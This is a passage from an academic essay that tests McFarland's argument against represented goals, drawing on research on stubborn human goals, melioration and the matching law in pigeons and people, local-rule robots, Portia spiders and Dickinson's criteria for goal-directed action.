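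This supports the claim that rigidity is harmful, but not the claim that goals have to be rigid, because the researchers produced the rigidity by deleting the agent's other interests. The intact agent could plan ahead and still take opportunities as they arose. When the researchers removed its ability to plan, it did worse.

The night watchman robot shows how a goal can be one consideration among several. Suppose the robot stores the coordinates of its charger and scores each possible action on every cycle. The score for docking rises with the square of the missing charge, and the score for investigating a noise rises with its loudness. With its battery 60% full, the robot checks a noise in the loading bay, but at 15% it ignores a similar noise and drives to the stored coordinates. The representation guides it all the way to the charger, so the robot is goal-directed on that journey, but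 whether it sets out depends on a trade-off between the two scores.

The state-space approach makes the two ideas look even closer. A deficit is the difference between a present level and a desired level. If a system stores the desired levels of food and water, measures the present ones and acts to reduce the sum of the squared differences, it represents goals in the sense that a thermostat does. It also balances its needs exactly as step 2 describes. McFarland could reply that in animals the desired levels are built into the procedure and no separate token stands for them. That may be true, but it would be a discovery about animal bodies and brains, not something implied by the need to make trade-offs.

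A system might also use a trade-off to choose a goal and then keep to it for a while. In the example with hunger and thirst, suppose the animal adopts the goal of getting its hunger down to 2, then switches to drinking. It eats four times and drinks twice, for a total penalty of 144, and no other sequence gives a lower one. The animal that ate until its hunger was 0 did badly because it chose the wrong stopping point, not because it kept to one.

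A weaker version of step 3 is more defensible. Perhaps a system that has adopted a goal will tend to stick to it somewhat more than current costs and benefits justify. Many people would recognise this in themselves. But the conclusion that good design excludes goals would then require the further premise that this extra persistence does more harm than good.

### Why it can pay to stick to a goal

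Research on people gives some reason to doubt that premise. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, define goals as mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behaviour, which is close to McFarland's usage. They call a goal stable if having chosen it makes a person more likely to take actions that serve it. Researchers can detect this by offering people the same options before and after they choose a goal.

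In one experiment that they review, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned before choosing how much effort each goal would take, and others learned this only afterwards. Those who learned afterwards tended strongly to keep the goal they had chosen. They had not yet put anything into it, so the familiar explanation that people hate to waste what they have already put in cannot account for this.

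In another experiment, which Holton published with different co-authors in 2024, participants progressed in small steps towards a chosen goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed independently. The best strategy was to switch goals now and then. As they progressed, the participants paid less and less attention to the alternatives, which no longer had much influence on their choices or response times. But they still reacted when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

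Step 3 is therefore half right about these people. They held to their goals when better opportunities appeared, and so lost some of the reward available in the task. But they did not persist unconditionally, because they still responded to bad news about the goal itself. Their behaviour resembles a rule biologists use to model foraging, in which an animal leaves a patch of food once the patch is worth less than a stored average for the surroundings. An animal can follow this rule without examining the alternatives or representing a goal.

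The review argues that persistence that loses points in a laboratory may be useful elsewhere, partly because it saves effort. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne no longer has to consider every other recipe and can concentrate on planning this one. The plan can still change. If the local shop has no pasta sheets, people will often drive to another shop before they consider a different dish. In an experiment with a sequence of decisions, participants tended to use cached values to choose a goal and model-based planning to reach it, which spared them from evaluating every possible outcome. Other people may also depend on the decision. If a housemate has already bought the pasta sheets, changing the dish wastes their time as well.

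Persistence can also protect a decision from passing temptations. People often prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off, then change their minds as the smaller one comes within reach. This happens if, for example, a reward of size A that is D hours away has a present value of A/(1 + D). Suppose a home-cooked meal is worth 10 and a takeaway meal is worth 5 but is available two hours earlier. Ten hours before the takeaway meal is available, its present value is 5/11, or about 0.45, and that of the home-cooked meal is 10/13, or about 0.77. Once the person is outside the takeaway shop, the values are 5 and about 3.3. A person who acts on current values will cook only if they never walk past the shop. Someone who has settled on cooking may pay less attention to the takeaway meal or find it less attractive.

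This is awkward for an argument that contrasts pursuing goals with balancing present costs and benefits. The weights given to those costs and benefits can be unreliable, and a goal chosen earlier may then lead to a better result.

Finally, Holton and colleagues suggest that goals can motivate people when the real benefits are too distant or abstract to do so. They borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who observed that people may start a game for exercise or company but soon find themselves trying to win. Scoring gives the players something definite to aim at, which "being healthy" does not. But they may keep trying to win after the game has stopped doing them any good.

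The evidence for these proposals about why persistence might be useful is uneven. People clearly stick to goals, but it is harder to show that this improves their lives overall. The review leaves open whether people adjust their commitment to suit their circumstances, and whether other species have stable goals. It also suggests that commitment may be weaker for basic needs such as hunger than for abstract aims such as climbing a mountain. McFarland was mainly concerned with animals that have to eat, drink and avoid predators, so his account could be right about them even if people often benefit from persisting.

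### From good design to mechanism

The inference to step 4 has a further weakness. According to the publisher's synopsis of McFarland and Bösser's book, intelligent behaviour is defined by its outcome, not by the mechanism that produces it. If so, good behaviour cannot show that a system lacks represented goals, just as it could not with the charging robots. An animal that aims to reduce its hunger to 2 before it drinks could take the same six steps, with the same total of 144, as one that follows accurate stored values.

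Selection could still favour whichever mechanism needed fewer resources. The animal with stored values needs numbers for each of the 20 combinations of hunger and thirst in which it might have to choose. The animal with the goal needs to store only the number 2, but it also needs some way of working out that 2 is the right place to stop, and of finding a different stopping place if it starts the day thirstier. Which mechanism needs fewer resources would depend on how varied the animal's days are and how often it could reuse what it had stored.

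## Whether human purposes are an exception

According to Okasha, McFarland held in 1989 that not even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed, and that our belief that we act on goals is a delusion that natural selection has programmed into us. Yet people look like the obvious exception to his account, because they can state a goal before acting on it. Someone leaving for the station, for example, can already say which train she means to catch.

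This goes well beyond the argument from trade-offs, because it concerns what people believe about themselves as well as how they work. McFarland had joined the argument about intentions in 1983 with *Intentions as goads*, a commentary on an article by Dennett, who encouraged ethologists to describe animals as if they had beliefs and desires. McFarland called his second chapter in the 1989 debate *The Teleological Imperative*. A teleological explanation accounts for something by the purpose it serves, and if McFarland was right, people can hardly help explaining behaviour that way.

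### The advantage of believing in purposes

Natural selection would favour such a belief only if it, or whatever produces it, brought some advantage. According to Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996), McFarland found one in communication. Rivals can exploit an animal they can predict, so an animal benefits from keeping its inner workings hard to read. But an animal that reveals nothing can't easily share food or the work of raising young. It does best by telling others enough of the truth to stay credible while keeping some options open. To do this, it has to control what it communicates about its own behaviour, such as whether it is trying to catch fish or just resting.

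The animal then has the same problem as an ethologist watching it. Its behaviour comes from many control circuits that compete, merge and reinforce one another, and nothing marks where one activity ends and the next begins. Its listeners want a clear answer, so it picks the nearest category, as people do on a form that has no box for "none of the above". Dennett calls this "approximating confabulation". The animal labels its tendencies as if explicit goals governed them, and may then come to believe the labels.

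Suppose a man gets up from his desk. He has been sitting for an hour, the room is stuffy, he is slightly thirsty and he has reached a dull part of his work. A colleague asks where he is going, and he says he is getting some coffee. The answer lets the colleague ask for a cup too, and it hides the man's boredom. It also presents four weak tendencies as one goal, and he may well believe it himself.

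Dennett adds that few animals could profit from this kind of communication, because few can keep a secret. A wildebeest that smells a lion before its neighbours do has no time to exploit the fact. In experiments in the 1970s, the primatologist Emil Menzel showed one chimpanzee where he had hidden food while the others were shut in a cage. The chimpanzee often then deceived the others, but only because Menzel had given it information they lacked. Dennett concludes that human thinking could not emerge until there was talking, which could not emerge until there were secrets to keep. If so, people may be an exception after all, at least in having explicit representations of their own goals, whether or not those representations control what they do.

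### Whether the disposition is evidence

A belief can be true even if natural selection gave it to us. A walker who jumps at every curved stick would jump at a snake too. His jumping is poor evidence that there is a snake, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Similarly, a built-in tendency to see purposes would explain why they seem obvious, and would make how obvious they seem poor evidence that they exist. McFarland needed some further reason to call the belief in purposes a delusion.

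Scientists also disagree about how fundamental the tendency to see purpose is. Kelemen (1999) describes the assumption that objects exist for a purpose as a fundamental part of adult thought. She also considers it useful, because asking what an unfamiliar object is for narrows the possible explanations of it and helps predict what it will do. Okasha notes that many studies find a bias, from a young age, towards seeing purpose where there is none, and he suspects that scientists and philosophers may share it.

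But *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013) questions the theory that people are naturally inclined to see natural things as designed. Infants seem to distinguish natural things from artefacts, so it is odd that schoolchildren would confuse them. And if people need a Western scientific education to overcome the bias, it is hard to explain how indigenous people without that education become experts on the plants and animals around them.

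That dispute is about mistakes, but people may be right when they explain each other's actions by purposes. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) separates two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation refers to an earlier condition that brought the action about. A teleological one refers to the outcome that follows, and people accept it if that outcome makes the action reasonable in the circumstances. For example, they would accept "She took the stairs to avoid the queue" if there was a queue at the lift and the stairs went to the right floor.

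Neither of these checks involves looking inside her head, so our readiness to accept such explanations is little evidence about causes. This partly supports McFarland, but if the explanation was never a claim about inner causes, someone who accepts it isn't deluded about them.

### The replies in the 1989 debate

The Oxford seminars began by looking for a way to tell intentional behaviour from other behaviour through close observation. Montefiore and Noble, introducing the book by McFarland and colleagues, admit that nobody found one. The participants came to ask instead why people use intentional concepts, and whether people need them to explain what humans and perhaps other animals do. McFarland attributed people's use of these concepts to natural selection.

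According to the publisher's summary of the book by McFarland and colleagues, Montefiore argued that no account of the meaningful use of language can do without the concepts of goal and intention, and that we must therefore acknowledge their importance in understanding human behaviour. A parrot can make the sounds "the kettle is on", but a person who says this normally means to tell somebody something. The point seems to apply to McFarland as well, since he presumably meant to persuade his readers. Montefiore and Noble notice that they are in the same position, because their first sentence declares what they intend the volume to do, but they leave open what this proves.

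McFarland could reply that people would find the concept of intention indispensable if natural selection had built it into them. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because if nobody ever means anything, nobody can assert that purposes are a delusion. But meaning something may not require a speaker to represent a goal explicitly. Fluent speakers often seem to find out how a sentence will end only as they finish it. Montefiore's argument is therefore stronger as a defence of the concept of intention than as evidence about what happens inside a speaker.

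Noble drew on physiology and computer science to argue that intentions do not cause neural events, although intentionality is responsible for our actions. A chess program can illustrate how both claims might be true. If a spectator asks why the program moved its rook, "to protect the queen" may be the right answer. But each voltage in the computer results from earlier voltages, and an engineer who searched the circuits would not find the protection of the queen among the causes.

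McFarland could accept the first half of Noble's position. The second half conflicts with the claim that purposes are a delusion, though the two men may have had different things in mind. A represented goal, as McFarland later defined it, is a physical item and can be a cause in the ordinary way. For example, the coordinates in the night watchman robot's memory help determine which currents reach its wheels. Montefiore and Noble warn that scientists are tempted to treat real disagreements as matters of terminology, and this dispute seems to be partly a real disagreement and partly a matter of terminology.

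Wilkes asked more basic questions about the nature of explanation. These matter because whether scientists can drop purposes depends partly on what they want to explain. A physiologist could trace every muscle contraction that took the man from his desk to the door without answering the colleague who asked where he was going. Lockery took a more practical approach and outlined how physiologists might study intentional behaviour.

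Dennett (1989), in *Cognitive Ethology*, considered what artificial intelligence research could learn from the study of animals. His general position, as Okasha describes it, is that no sharp line separates real goals from "as if" goals, and that we should ask only whether it is useful to describe a creature in terms of beliefs and desires. If he is right, McFarland's claim that human behaviour is not *genuinely* goal-directed loses most of its content, because such descriptions are more useful for people than for anything else. Okasha agrees that there may be no sharp line, but points out that there could still be clear cases on either side.

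Only McFarland contributed to a third round of the debate, with *Swan Song of a Phoenix*, the book's last chapter. The editors say he wanted to respond to criticisms and develop his position further, and they present the chapter as the start of another round rather than a summary.

### Whether McFarland rejected mental representation

Okasha suggests that McFarland denied goals even to people because he rejected mental representation altogether, seeing no way to reconcile everyday talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience. Okasha compares this with *eliminative materialism*, which the philosopher Paul Churchland defended in 1981. Churchland argued that our everyday psychology is a theory, and a bad one, so beliefs and desires might turn out to be no more real than caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought carried heat.

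The comparison is a little awkward, because a delusion is a false belief, and an eliminative materialist can't consistently say that people have beliefs. McFarland could have avoided the problem by saying that natural selection built brains that produce talk of purposes, and that this talk describes nothing.

The comparison is harder to reconcile with Dennett's report. Okasha and Dennett both cite McFarland's opening chapter in the 1989 volume, but in Dennett's version people do acquire representations of their intentions, and mistakenly think that these governed their actions from the start. Dennett describes these representations as a menu of options from which the agent chooses, which suggests that they have some influence on behaviour once they exist. This version seems more plausible as a theory of people, and it fits better with what McFarland wrote about robots in 2008.

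The argument from trade-offs does not depend on either version. Its claim is that a design with a represented goal does worse than its rivals, which presupposes that something could represent a goal. Doubt about all mental representation would answer the objection that a represented goal can be one consideration among several, but it would also make the argument redundant, at least for animals and people.

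People often feel certain that they act on goals, and they may offer this as evidence against McFarland. The teleological imperative also helps him here, because if people tend to invent goals for themselves, their testimony is weaker evidence. To make this point, he only needed to show that people can be wrong about why they act, which most of us would grant.

### A written plan

Suppose a woman wants a garden shed. She draws it on paper, two metres by three with the door facing the house, and builds it over five weekends.

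The drawing appears to satisfy McFarland's definition of an explicit representation. The ink is a physically identifiable carrier of the information, and the woman is its user. The drawing also shows the finished state, whereas a list of cuts to make would have been closer to a mere procedure.

The drawing also guides what she does. If her son changes the 3 to a 4 before she has learnt the measurements, she will order longer boards and build a longer shed. An engineer could do the same to the night watchman robot by overwriting its stored coordinates. When the shop has no pine, she buys larch, and when a wall comes out short, she adds a board, because she is comparing the shed with the drawing.

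McFarland could object that the drawing is outside her, whereas his definitions concern what a system represents within itself. But she can leave the drawing at home and still ask for the right lengths at the timber yard, so her brain must retain the measurements until then. It is less clear that her brain retains them as a token. They might exist as small changes spread over many connections between neurons, with no part that an investigator could pick out. A strict realist might therefore accept that there is a representation on the paper but doubt that there is one in her head.

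Dennett takes a distinction from the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith that makes this doubt less persuasive. They point out that knowledge built into a network's connections is hard to separate out and use for another problem, whereas symbols can be moved and recombined. The woman can describe her shed over the telephone to a builder, who could put up the same one, or she can move the door and leave everything else alone. She could do neither if she had only tendencies to saw and hammer. So she can use the information as people use explicit representations, even if nobody knows how her brain stores it.

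When the son alters the drawing, his mother builds a different shed, so her plan affects the result. This answers another objection, that the drawing only labels what she would have done anyway. The objection does hold for some written goals, since a man who resolves on paper to run every morning might have run just as often without the resolution.

She might also abandon the shed if she hurt her back or the price of timber doubled. Present costs and benefits may well determine whether she works on it this weekend, but they don't determine that it should be three metres long.

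One case of this kind is enough to refute the claim that no human behaviour is goal-directed. But much of McFarland's view could still be true, because most of what the woman does on a Saturday is not in the drawing. She shifts her weight, reaches for a hammer, slows down and stops for tea. She could give a purpose for each action if asked, but McFarland may be right that she would sometimes be making it up. We could not tell when from her answers alone, so experimenters would have to change the supposed goal and see whether her behaviour changed too, as they do when they devalue a reward.

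By 2008 McFarland's claims about people were much weaker than the view Okasha reports from 1989, though they did not amount to a retraction. He discussed experiments by the physiologist Michel Cabanac, who paid people to put up with discomfort and had them pay for sandwiches they liked to different degrees. Cabanac assumed that trading comfort or taste against money requires conscious thought. McFarland was not convinced, because an unconscious process can apparently take the place of a conscious motive. But people might sometimes have a conscious motive even if they don't need one. In the same book he complained that, unlike with a child, we cannot rely on language to find out what his dog wants. That would be an odd complaint if a child's account of her own wishes were a delusion.

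Okasha argues that if inner representations cause much of human behaviour, we have every reason to allow that they may do the same in some animals, given our common ancestry and similar nervous systems. The shed example does little to support this argument, because the woman relied on drawing and speech. If explicit goals arose from the need to tell others what one is doing, as in Dennett's version of McFarland's view, then animals that never faced that need may lack them. To support Okasha, researchers would need evidence of represented goals in behaviour that does not depend on language.

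## Evidence that behaviour follows local rules

McFarland thought that animals adjust to present advantages and disadvantages without aiming at any later state. If so, they should sometimes take what is better now even when it leaves them with less food overall. Psychologists typically test this by letting a hungry pigeon peck either of two keys for food. They can arrange the rewards so that choosing the immediately better option reduces the total amount of food the pigeon gets.

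### The matching law and melioration

Most of these experiments use two kinds of schedule. On a variable-interval schedule, a timer makes food available after an irregular wait, and the food stays available until the bird next pecks that key. On a variable-ratio schedule, the bird gets food only after pecking the key an irregular number of times, however much time passes.

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein (1990), in *Rational Choice Theory*, reports that choice approximately followed one rule in several hundred experiments, mainly on animals. This rule is the matching law:

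B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

B1 and B2 are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R1 and R2 are the amounts of food the bird gets from them. A pigeon that gets 30 of its 40 pieces of food from the left key will make about three quarters of its pecks there.

The law describes totals and leaves open how the bird arrives at them. One proposed explanation is *melioration*, the rule of shifting towards whichever option currently pays more per unit of time spent on it. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives the formal version:

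dp/dt = f(v1 − v2)

Here p is the share of choices that go to option 1, v1 and v2 are the two local rates of reward, and f is an increasing function that equals zero when the rates are equal. The share therefore rises while option 1 has the higher rate and settles when the rates are equal. Then R1/T1 = R2/T2, where T is time spent, which is the matching law rearranged with time in place of pecks. As *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out, the theory doesn't specify the period over which an animal calculates its local rates, which makes it harder to test.

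Melioration can leave an animal with less food than it could have obtained. Suppose a pigeon pecks once a second. Each peck on the ratio key has a 1 in 40 chance of producing food, so that key yields an average of 1.5 pieces per minute spent on it. The interval key sets up food after an average of 60 seconds. If the bird pecks the interval key once every 15 seconds and otherwise works on the ratio key, it collects about 0.88 pieces a minute from the interval key and 1.4 from the ratio key. The total is 2.28, and no other regular pattern of checking yields more.

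But the interval key now looks much richer, because the bird gets those 0.88 pieces from only four seconds of pecking. A meliorating bird will give that key more and more time, until it takes up about two thirds of the bird's time and yields only 1.5 pieces per minute spent there. Both keys then yield the same rate, so the bird's total is also 1.5 pieces a minute, and it has given up about a third of its food. Each change was a local improvement, but a bird that was climbing on total food would have shifted its time in the opposite direction.

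### Pigeons that give up food

Herrnstein describes a similar experiment he ran with Gene Heyman. A pigeon chose between two alternatives, each with its own clock that timed the food. One clock ran only while the pigeon was choosing that alternative, and the other ran all the time. The best policy was to work mostly on the first alternative and visit the second occasionally.

Two pigeons began a new pair of schedules close to this policy, because of what they had learned in the previous condition. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they spent more and more of their time on the alternative whose clock never stopped. Their overall earnings fell almost steadily, by more than a third. In the experiment as a whole, the pigeons earned food more slowly than they would have by choosing at random. A failure to discover the better policy is unlikely to explain this, since these two birds had started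 near it and moved away.

Houston, who developed the state-space approach with McFarland and Sibly, showed that a similar schedule governs the food supply of wild pied wagtails near Oxford. According to Herrnstein, field studies found that the wagtails also spend too much time on the source that needs only an occasional visit.

Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, tested melioration and maximisation on the same three pigeons. In the first condition, both theories predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right-hand key, and they did. In the second, melioration predicted a shift to between 75% and 87.5%, even though this would reduce the birds' total food. They shifted towards the key with the higher local rate of food, and got less food overall. FORRT's *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, an entry in an online atlas of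 replications, lists one replication, by Bland and colleagues in 2018. Most of their pigeons also followed changes in the local rates of reinforcement.

Researchers have disagreed about how far such results generalise. Prelec (1982) argued that the evidence strongly favoured matching, because animals seemed insensitive to how much their total food would change if they moved a little time from one option to the other. An animal that maximised its food would have to respond to these marginal trade-offs. Kagel, Battalio and Green replied in *Matching versus maximizing* that his argument had several flaws, and presented data that they took to show that maximising describes choice better.

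*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which Leonard Green and his co-authors gave pigeons two ratio keys. Pecks on the first key also counted towards the next food reward on the second. The pigeons pecked the second key too often to maximise their food, but less often than melioration predicted.

On balance, the pigeon experiments favour melioration over the theory that animals maximise their total food. They provide much less evidence about whether a pigeon represents the food it is working for. A bird could represent grain, want it and peck to get it, but still misjudge which division of its time would bring the most.

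### One peck at a time

The birds may be following a rule called momentary maximising, making whichever response is most likely to be rewarded at that moment, rather than comparing average rates. Hinson and Staddon (1983), in *Hill-climbing by pigeons*, tried to find out which choice rule the birds were using. They gave pigeons two types of paired schedule, including pairs of interval schedules whose reward rates they varied over different ranges for different birds. In a second paper that year, *Matching, maximizing, and hill-climbing*, they argued that momentary maximising explains both approximate matching and why animals consistently choose the better of two options in simple situations.

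Suppose one key sets up food after 30 seconds on average and another after 100. If the waits are completely irregular, the chance that food is waiting on a key is 1 − e^(−t/m), where t is the time since the bird last pecked that key and m is the average wait. The bird can therefore pick the better key by comparing t/m for the two. Just after a peck on the 100-second key, the 30-second key is the better choice, but the chance of food on the 100-second key rises the longer the bird stays away from it.

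At one peck a second, this bird settles into a cycle of three pecks on the rich key and one on the lean key. It makes 75% of its pecks on the rich key and gets about 77% of its food there, so it matches almost exactly without working out how much food either key has been supplying. It also collects about 98% of the food the two schedules could deliver. Matching on two interval schedules is therefore no evidence against maximising, because an animal that maximised its food would behave in much the same way.

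The rules lead to different rates of food on the combination of ratio and interval keys described earlier. A bird that picked the better key at each peck would alternate between the keys and earn about 1.73 pieces of food a minute. A meliorating bird would earn 1.5, and the maximum possible is 2.28.

Critics of Vaughan's interpretation argued that his birds, too, had been maximising from moment to moment. The reply was that this theory was too ambiguous for anyone but its developers to test. Both sides proposed local rules, and neither needed to assume that the bird represented the best overall policy. The experiments show that a local rule is enough to produce the pattern, but they don't show which rule the bird follows.

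The results of a different kind of test are hard for melioration to explain. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* describes experiments by Belke and later by Gibbon in which pigeons learned two pairs of coloured keys. Food became available every 40 seconds on average on both the red key and the green key. Red was paired with blue, where food became available twice as often, and green was paired with yellow, where it became available half as often. The experimenters then offered red and green together for the first time, in short tests without food.

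The birds preferred green by four to one. If they had matched during training, they would have spent a third of their time on red and two thirds on green, and got the same amount of food from each. Red would then have delivered twice as much food per second spent there, so a bird that remembered local rates should have preferred red. A bird that remembered only how often each key delivered food should have had no preference.

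The birds may instead have learned how attractive each key was compared with its partner. During training they would have favoured green over yellow by two to one, and blue over red by the same ratio. Carrying both tendencies into the test would produce a four-to-one preference. If so, the pigeons had stored something useful about each key, but it was misleading once the experimenters changed the alternatives.

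### People who know what they want

Herrnstein often gave people a riddle about tennis. Your opponent has come to the net, and you can either lob the ball over her head or hit a passing shot. A lob wins the point 90% of the time if she does not expect it at all, and 10% if she fully expects it. A passing shot wins 40% of the time if she does not expect it at all, and 30% if she fully expects it. How should you mix the two shots?

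Almost everyone who answers says they would use whichever shot is working better until the other overtakes it. If x is the proportion of lobs, and the opponent expects lobs in that proportion, a lob wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8x and a passing shot with probability 0.3 + 0.1x. These are equal when x is two thirds, and the player then wins about 37% of the points. But the overall success rate, 0.3 + 0.7x − 0.9x², is highest when about 39% of the shots are lobs, and the player would then win about 44% of the points.

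At this better mixture, a lob succeeds 59% of the time and a passing shot only 34%, so the player seems to have reason to lob more, but doing so would make all the other lobs less surprising. Herrnstein says that nobody he gave the riddle to ever noticed this on their own, and that many were still puzzled after he explained it.

The players in the riddle are climbing the wrong hill. A player who keeps moving towards the more successful shot is climbing the curve 0.6x − 0.45x², whose slope is the difference between the two shots' success rates. The curve peaks at two thirds, where the player wins fewer points than at 39%.

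Answers to a riddle may not predict what people do for money. In a laboratory version by Herrnstein, Prelec and Vaughan, 17 people could press either of two keys whenever a light came on, and each press earned two cents. The keys differed only in how long the person then waited for the next light. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the person had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices. Someone who always pressed key 2 waited four seconds each time, and someone who always pressed key 1 waited six.

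After 100 practice choices, participants had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. Always choosing key 1 brought in only 67% as much as always choosing key 2. Nobody found the best strategy, and all but one person chose key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% of them chose it at least nine times out of ten. Some people worked for many more sessions without any systematic change.

These people certainly had a goal. The experimenters told them that it was in their interest to complete as many choices as possible, and they could presumably have repeated this instruction at any point, yet they still meliorated. Melioration in a pigeon is therefore poor evidence that the pigeon has no goal, though it does suggest that the pigeon doesn't work out how its present choices will affect its later ones.

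People sometimes come closer to maximising, and Herrnstein and colleagues studied what helps them do so, using a computerised "money machine" that dropped coins from a left or right hopper. In their first experiment, the value of each coin depended on how often the person had chosen the right-hand hopper over the last 6 or the last 20 choices. Melioration predicted that people would choose the right-hand hopper about 20% of the time, while the best policy was to choose it about 86% of the time. The 64 participants made 150 practice choices and then 400 for money.

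The researchers scored the later choices on an index where 1 meant choosing the right-hand hopper exactly as often as the best policy required and 0 meant being as far from that rate as a meliorator would be. Participants averaged 0.81 when the machine used the last 6 choices and 0.67 when it used the last 20. They also improved during the session. In the 20-choice condition, quite a few people divided their choices about equally, which might mean they were choosing almost at random.

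A second experiment, with 16 participants, used a less helpful arrangement in which each coin lost value as people chose it more often, much as a favourite food becomes less enjoyable the more often it is eaten. In the first experiment, both coins had lost value as people chose the left-hand hopper more often. The average score fell to about 0.5, and to 0.27 for those who started with a machine that based the coins' values on the last 20 choices. Across all six procedures, people were also more likely to earn less than they could have when their choices affected how quickly the coins came rather than how much they were worth. Explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly counteracted the tendency to meliorate.

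Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as rational choice*, note that other researchers have described melioration as a kind of temporal myopia. This label covers two different failings. A person may know that pressing key 1 will lengthen later waits but not care enough, or she may care about the whole ten minutes but not realise that her choices are lengthening the waits. Herrnstein and his co-authors accept that both may contribute, but the effect of the 6-choice and 20-choice machines points to the second, because the consequences of a choice are harder to notice when they are spread over a longer period.

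A learner with cached values could have the same trouble. If it treated every appearance of the light as the same situation, it would learn that key 1 has the shorter wait. If it tracked how many of its last ten choices were key 1 and stored separate values for each count, it could learn that key 2 is better in the long run. It would not need a representation of the money in either case. Melioration may therefore depend more on which situations a learner distinguishes than on whether it has a goal.

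### A robot with two needs

Local rules do badly in the experiments so far, which is a problem for McFarland's claim that selection favours systems that balance costs and benefits well. A defender of the claim could answer that pigeons evolved their rule in environments where it works.

Whether a rule works depends on the layout of the world. For example, suppose a robot needs electricity from one station and coolant from another. Each station has a beacon whose signal gets weaker with distance. The robot multiplies each deficit by the strength of the matching signal and goes to the station with the larger result, without storing a map or making a plan.

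In this example, the stations are three squares apart, and the robot starts one square from the charger and two from the coolant. It starts with deficits of 4 units of electricity and 5 of coolant. In each step it can move one square or, at a station, reduce the relevant deficit by 1. The penalty for each step is the sum of the squared deficits, as in the hunger and thirst example. The signal strength is 1 / (1 + distance).

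The charger's pull is 4/2 = 2 and the coolant's is 5/3, or about 1.67, so the robot starts with the charger. When it has reduced its electricity deficit to 1, the charger's pull is 1 and the coolant's is 5/4, so it leaves for the coolant. It removes the whole coolant deficit, then returns for the last unit of electricity. The total penalty is 246, and no other sequence of moves gives a lower total.

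In another case, the coolant is moved to five squares from the robot and six from the charger, and the robot has deficits of 3 for electricity and 6 for coolant. The charger's pull is 1.5 and the coolant's is 1, so the robot charges first. Its total penalty is 429, compared with 393 if it had gone straight to the coolant. The rule does about 9% worse than the best plan here because the coolant, which the robot needs more, is too far away to pull it strongly enough.

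A robot that stored the positions of both stations could find the better route. In the first layout, however, the local rule does as well as any plan, so someone who saw the robot only in that layout would have no reason to infer that it was following a plan.

Natural selection can also shape the quantity that a local rule responds to. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, simulated populations of agents that learned by evaluating the consequences of their actions. The agents' methods of evaluation evolved along with their behaviour, and agents that looked ahead predicted only the immediate future. In some cases, the agents evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve their results. The evaluations also tended to distort the world systematically, and some distortions helped the agents behave well.

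However, the worlds in these simulations were unusually favourable to short-sighted agents. Each had 16 possible states and four actions. In one, a state was a row of four binary digits, and each action flipped one digit. The agent gained a point in any state with two 1s, lost a point in any state with three or four, and otherwise scored nothing. Since each flip changes the number of 1s by one, the agent can't gain a point on two steps in a row. Its best strategy is to alternate between states with one 1 and states with two, and an agent that always chooses the best immediate result will do the same.

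The other two worlds have the same property, so foresight could not have improved on a good one-step choice in any of them. Batali and Grundy's results support the idea that selection can give an animal a useful quantity to maximise by hill-climbing, but they don't show how such an animal would cope where the best immediate step leads to a bad outcome later.

### The spider's detour

The way *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, hunts seems to need foresight. The spiders can reach prey by going round an obstacle, even though this means losing sight of the prey on the way. Before setting off, they appear to scan the terrain carefully, as if choosing a route.

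Okasha recounts a simpler explanation from Barrett. Experiments indicate that the spider decides which way to move at each moment based on whether it sees horizontal lines. A branch or ledge would presumably look like such a line, so a spider that follows lines will often follow a continuous path. This leads it to its prey by the most direct route. Okasha concludes that the spider isn't planning, and that explaining its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires would make it harder to understand.

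This is stronger evidence than showing only that the spider could have used a local rule. If the presence or absence of lines changes where the spider turns, a local rule explains its steering better than a stored plan of the whole route does. The spider resembles the lamp-following robot in this respect, except that the lines it follows lie along the route to the prey rather than at the prey.

But the rule explains only how the spider chooses its direction. It does not explain why the spider sets out after seeing prey, and it leaves open whether the spider retains any information about that prey while an obstacle hides it. A spider could navigate entirely by lines and still keep some record of what it was hunting, just as a driver can follow road signs to a town and still know why she is going there.

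An experimenter could test whether the spider keeps a record of its prey by letting it see the prey, waiting until the prey was out of sight, and then replacing it with a different animal. If the spider kept no record, it should treat the substitute as it would if it had seen that animal from the start. If it hesitated or turned away only when the prey had changed, the scanning rule could not explain the difference, because the lines along the route would be the same in both cases.

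## Evidence that behaviour follows represented outcomes

Since about 1980, psychologists have run tests on rats similar to the proposed spider test. They train rats to press a lever for food, then devalue the food. The lever and the cage stay the same, so if a rat presses less from the start of the test, something it has learned about the food must be affecting how much it presses.

### Dickinson's criteria

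The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two conditions that an action must meet to count as goal-directed rather than habitual. According to Okasha, Dickinson's *goal criterion* requires the action to depend on whether the animal wants its outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food pellets should press less once it stops wanting them. His *instrumental criterion* requires the action to depend on the causal link between action and outcome. If pellets start coming from pulling a chain instead of pressing the lever, the rat must be able to learn this. In effect, the animal needs a representation of how the outcome depends on its action. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

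Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. He accepts that an animal probably has to be able to learn before we can credit it with beliefs and desires. But learning which action causes which reward matters for reasoning of the form "if I did this, I would get that", and an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without reasoning that way.

Suppose a hungry chick sees a bowl of grain on wheels. The bowl rolls away when the chick runs towards it and comes closer when the chick backs off. A chick that kept chasing the bowl would fail the instrumental criterion, but it might still be running because it represents the grain and wants it. The robot with the stored coordinates would fail too, since it can't learn about causes, yet it is goal-directed in McFarland's sense.

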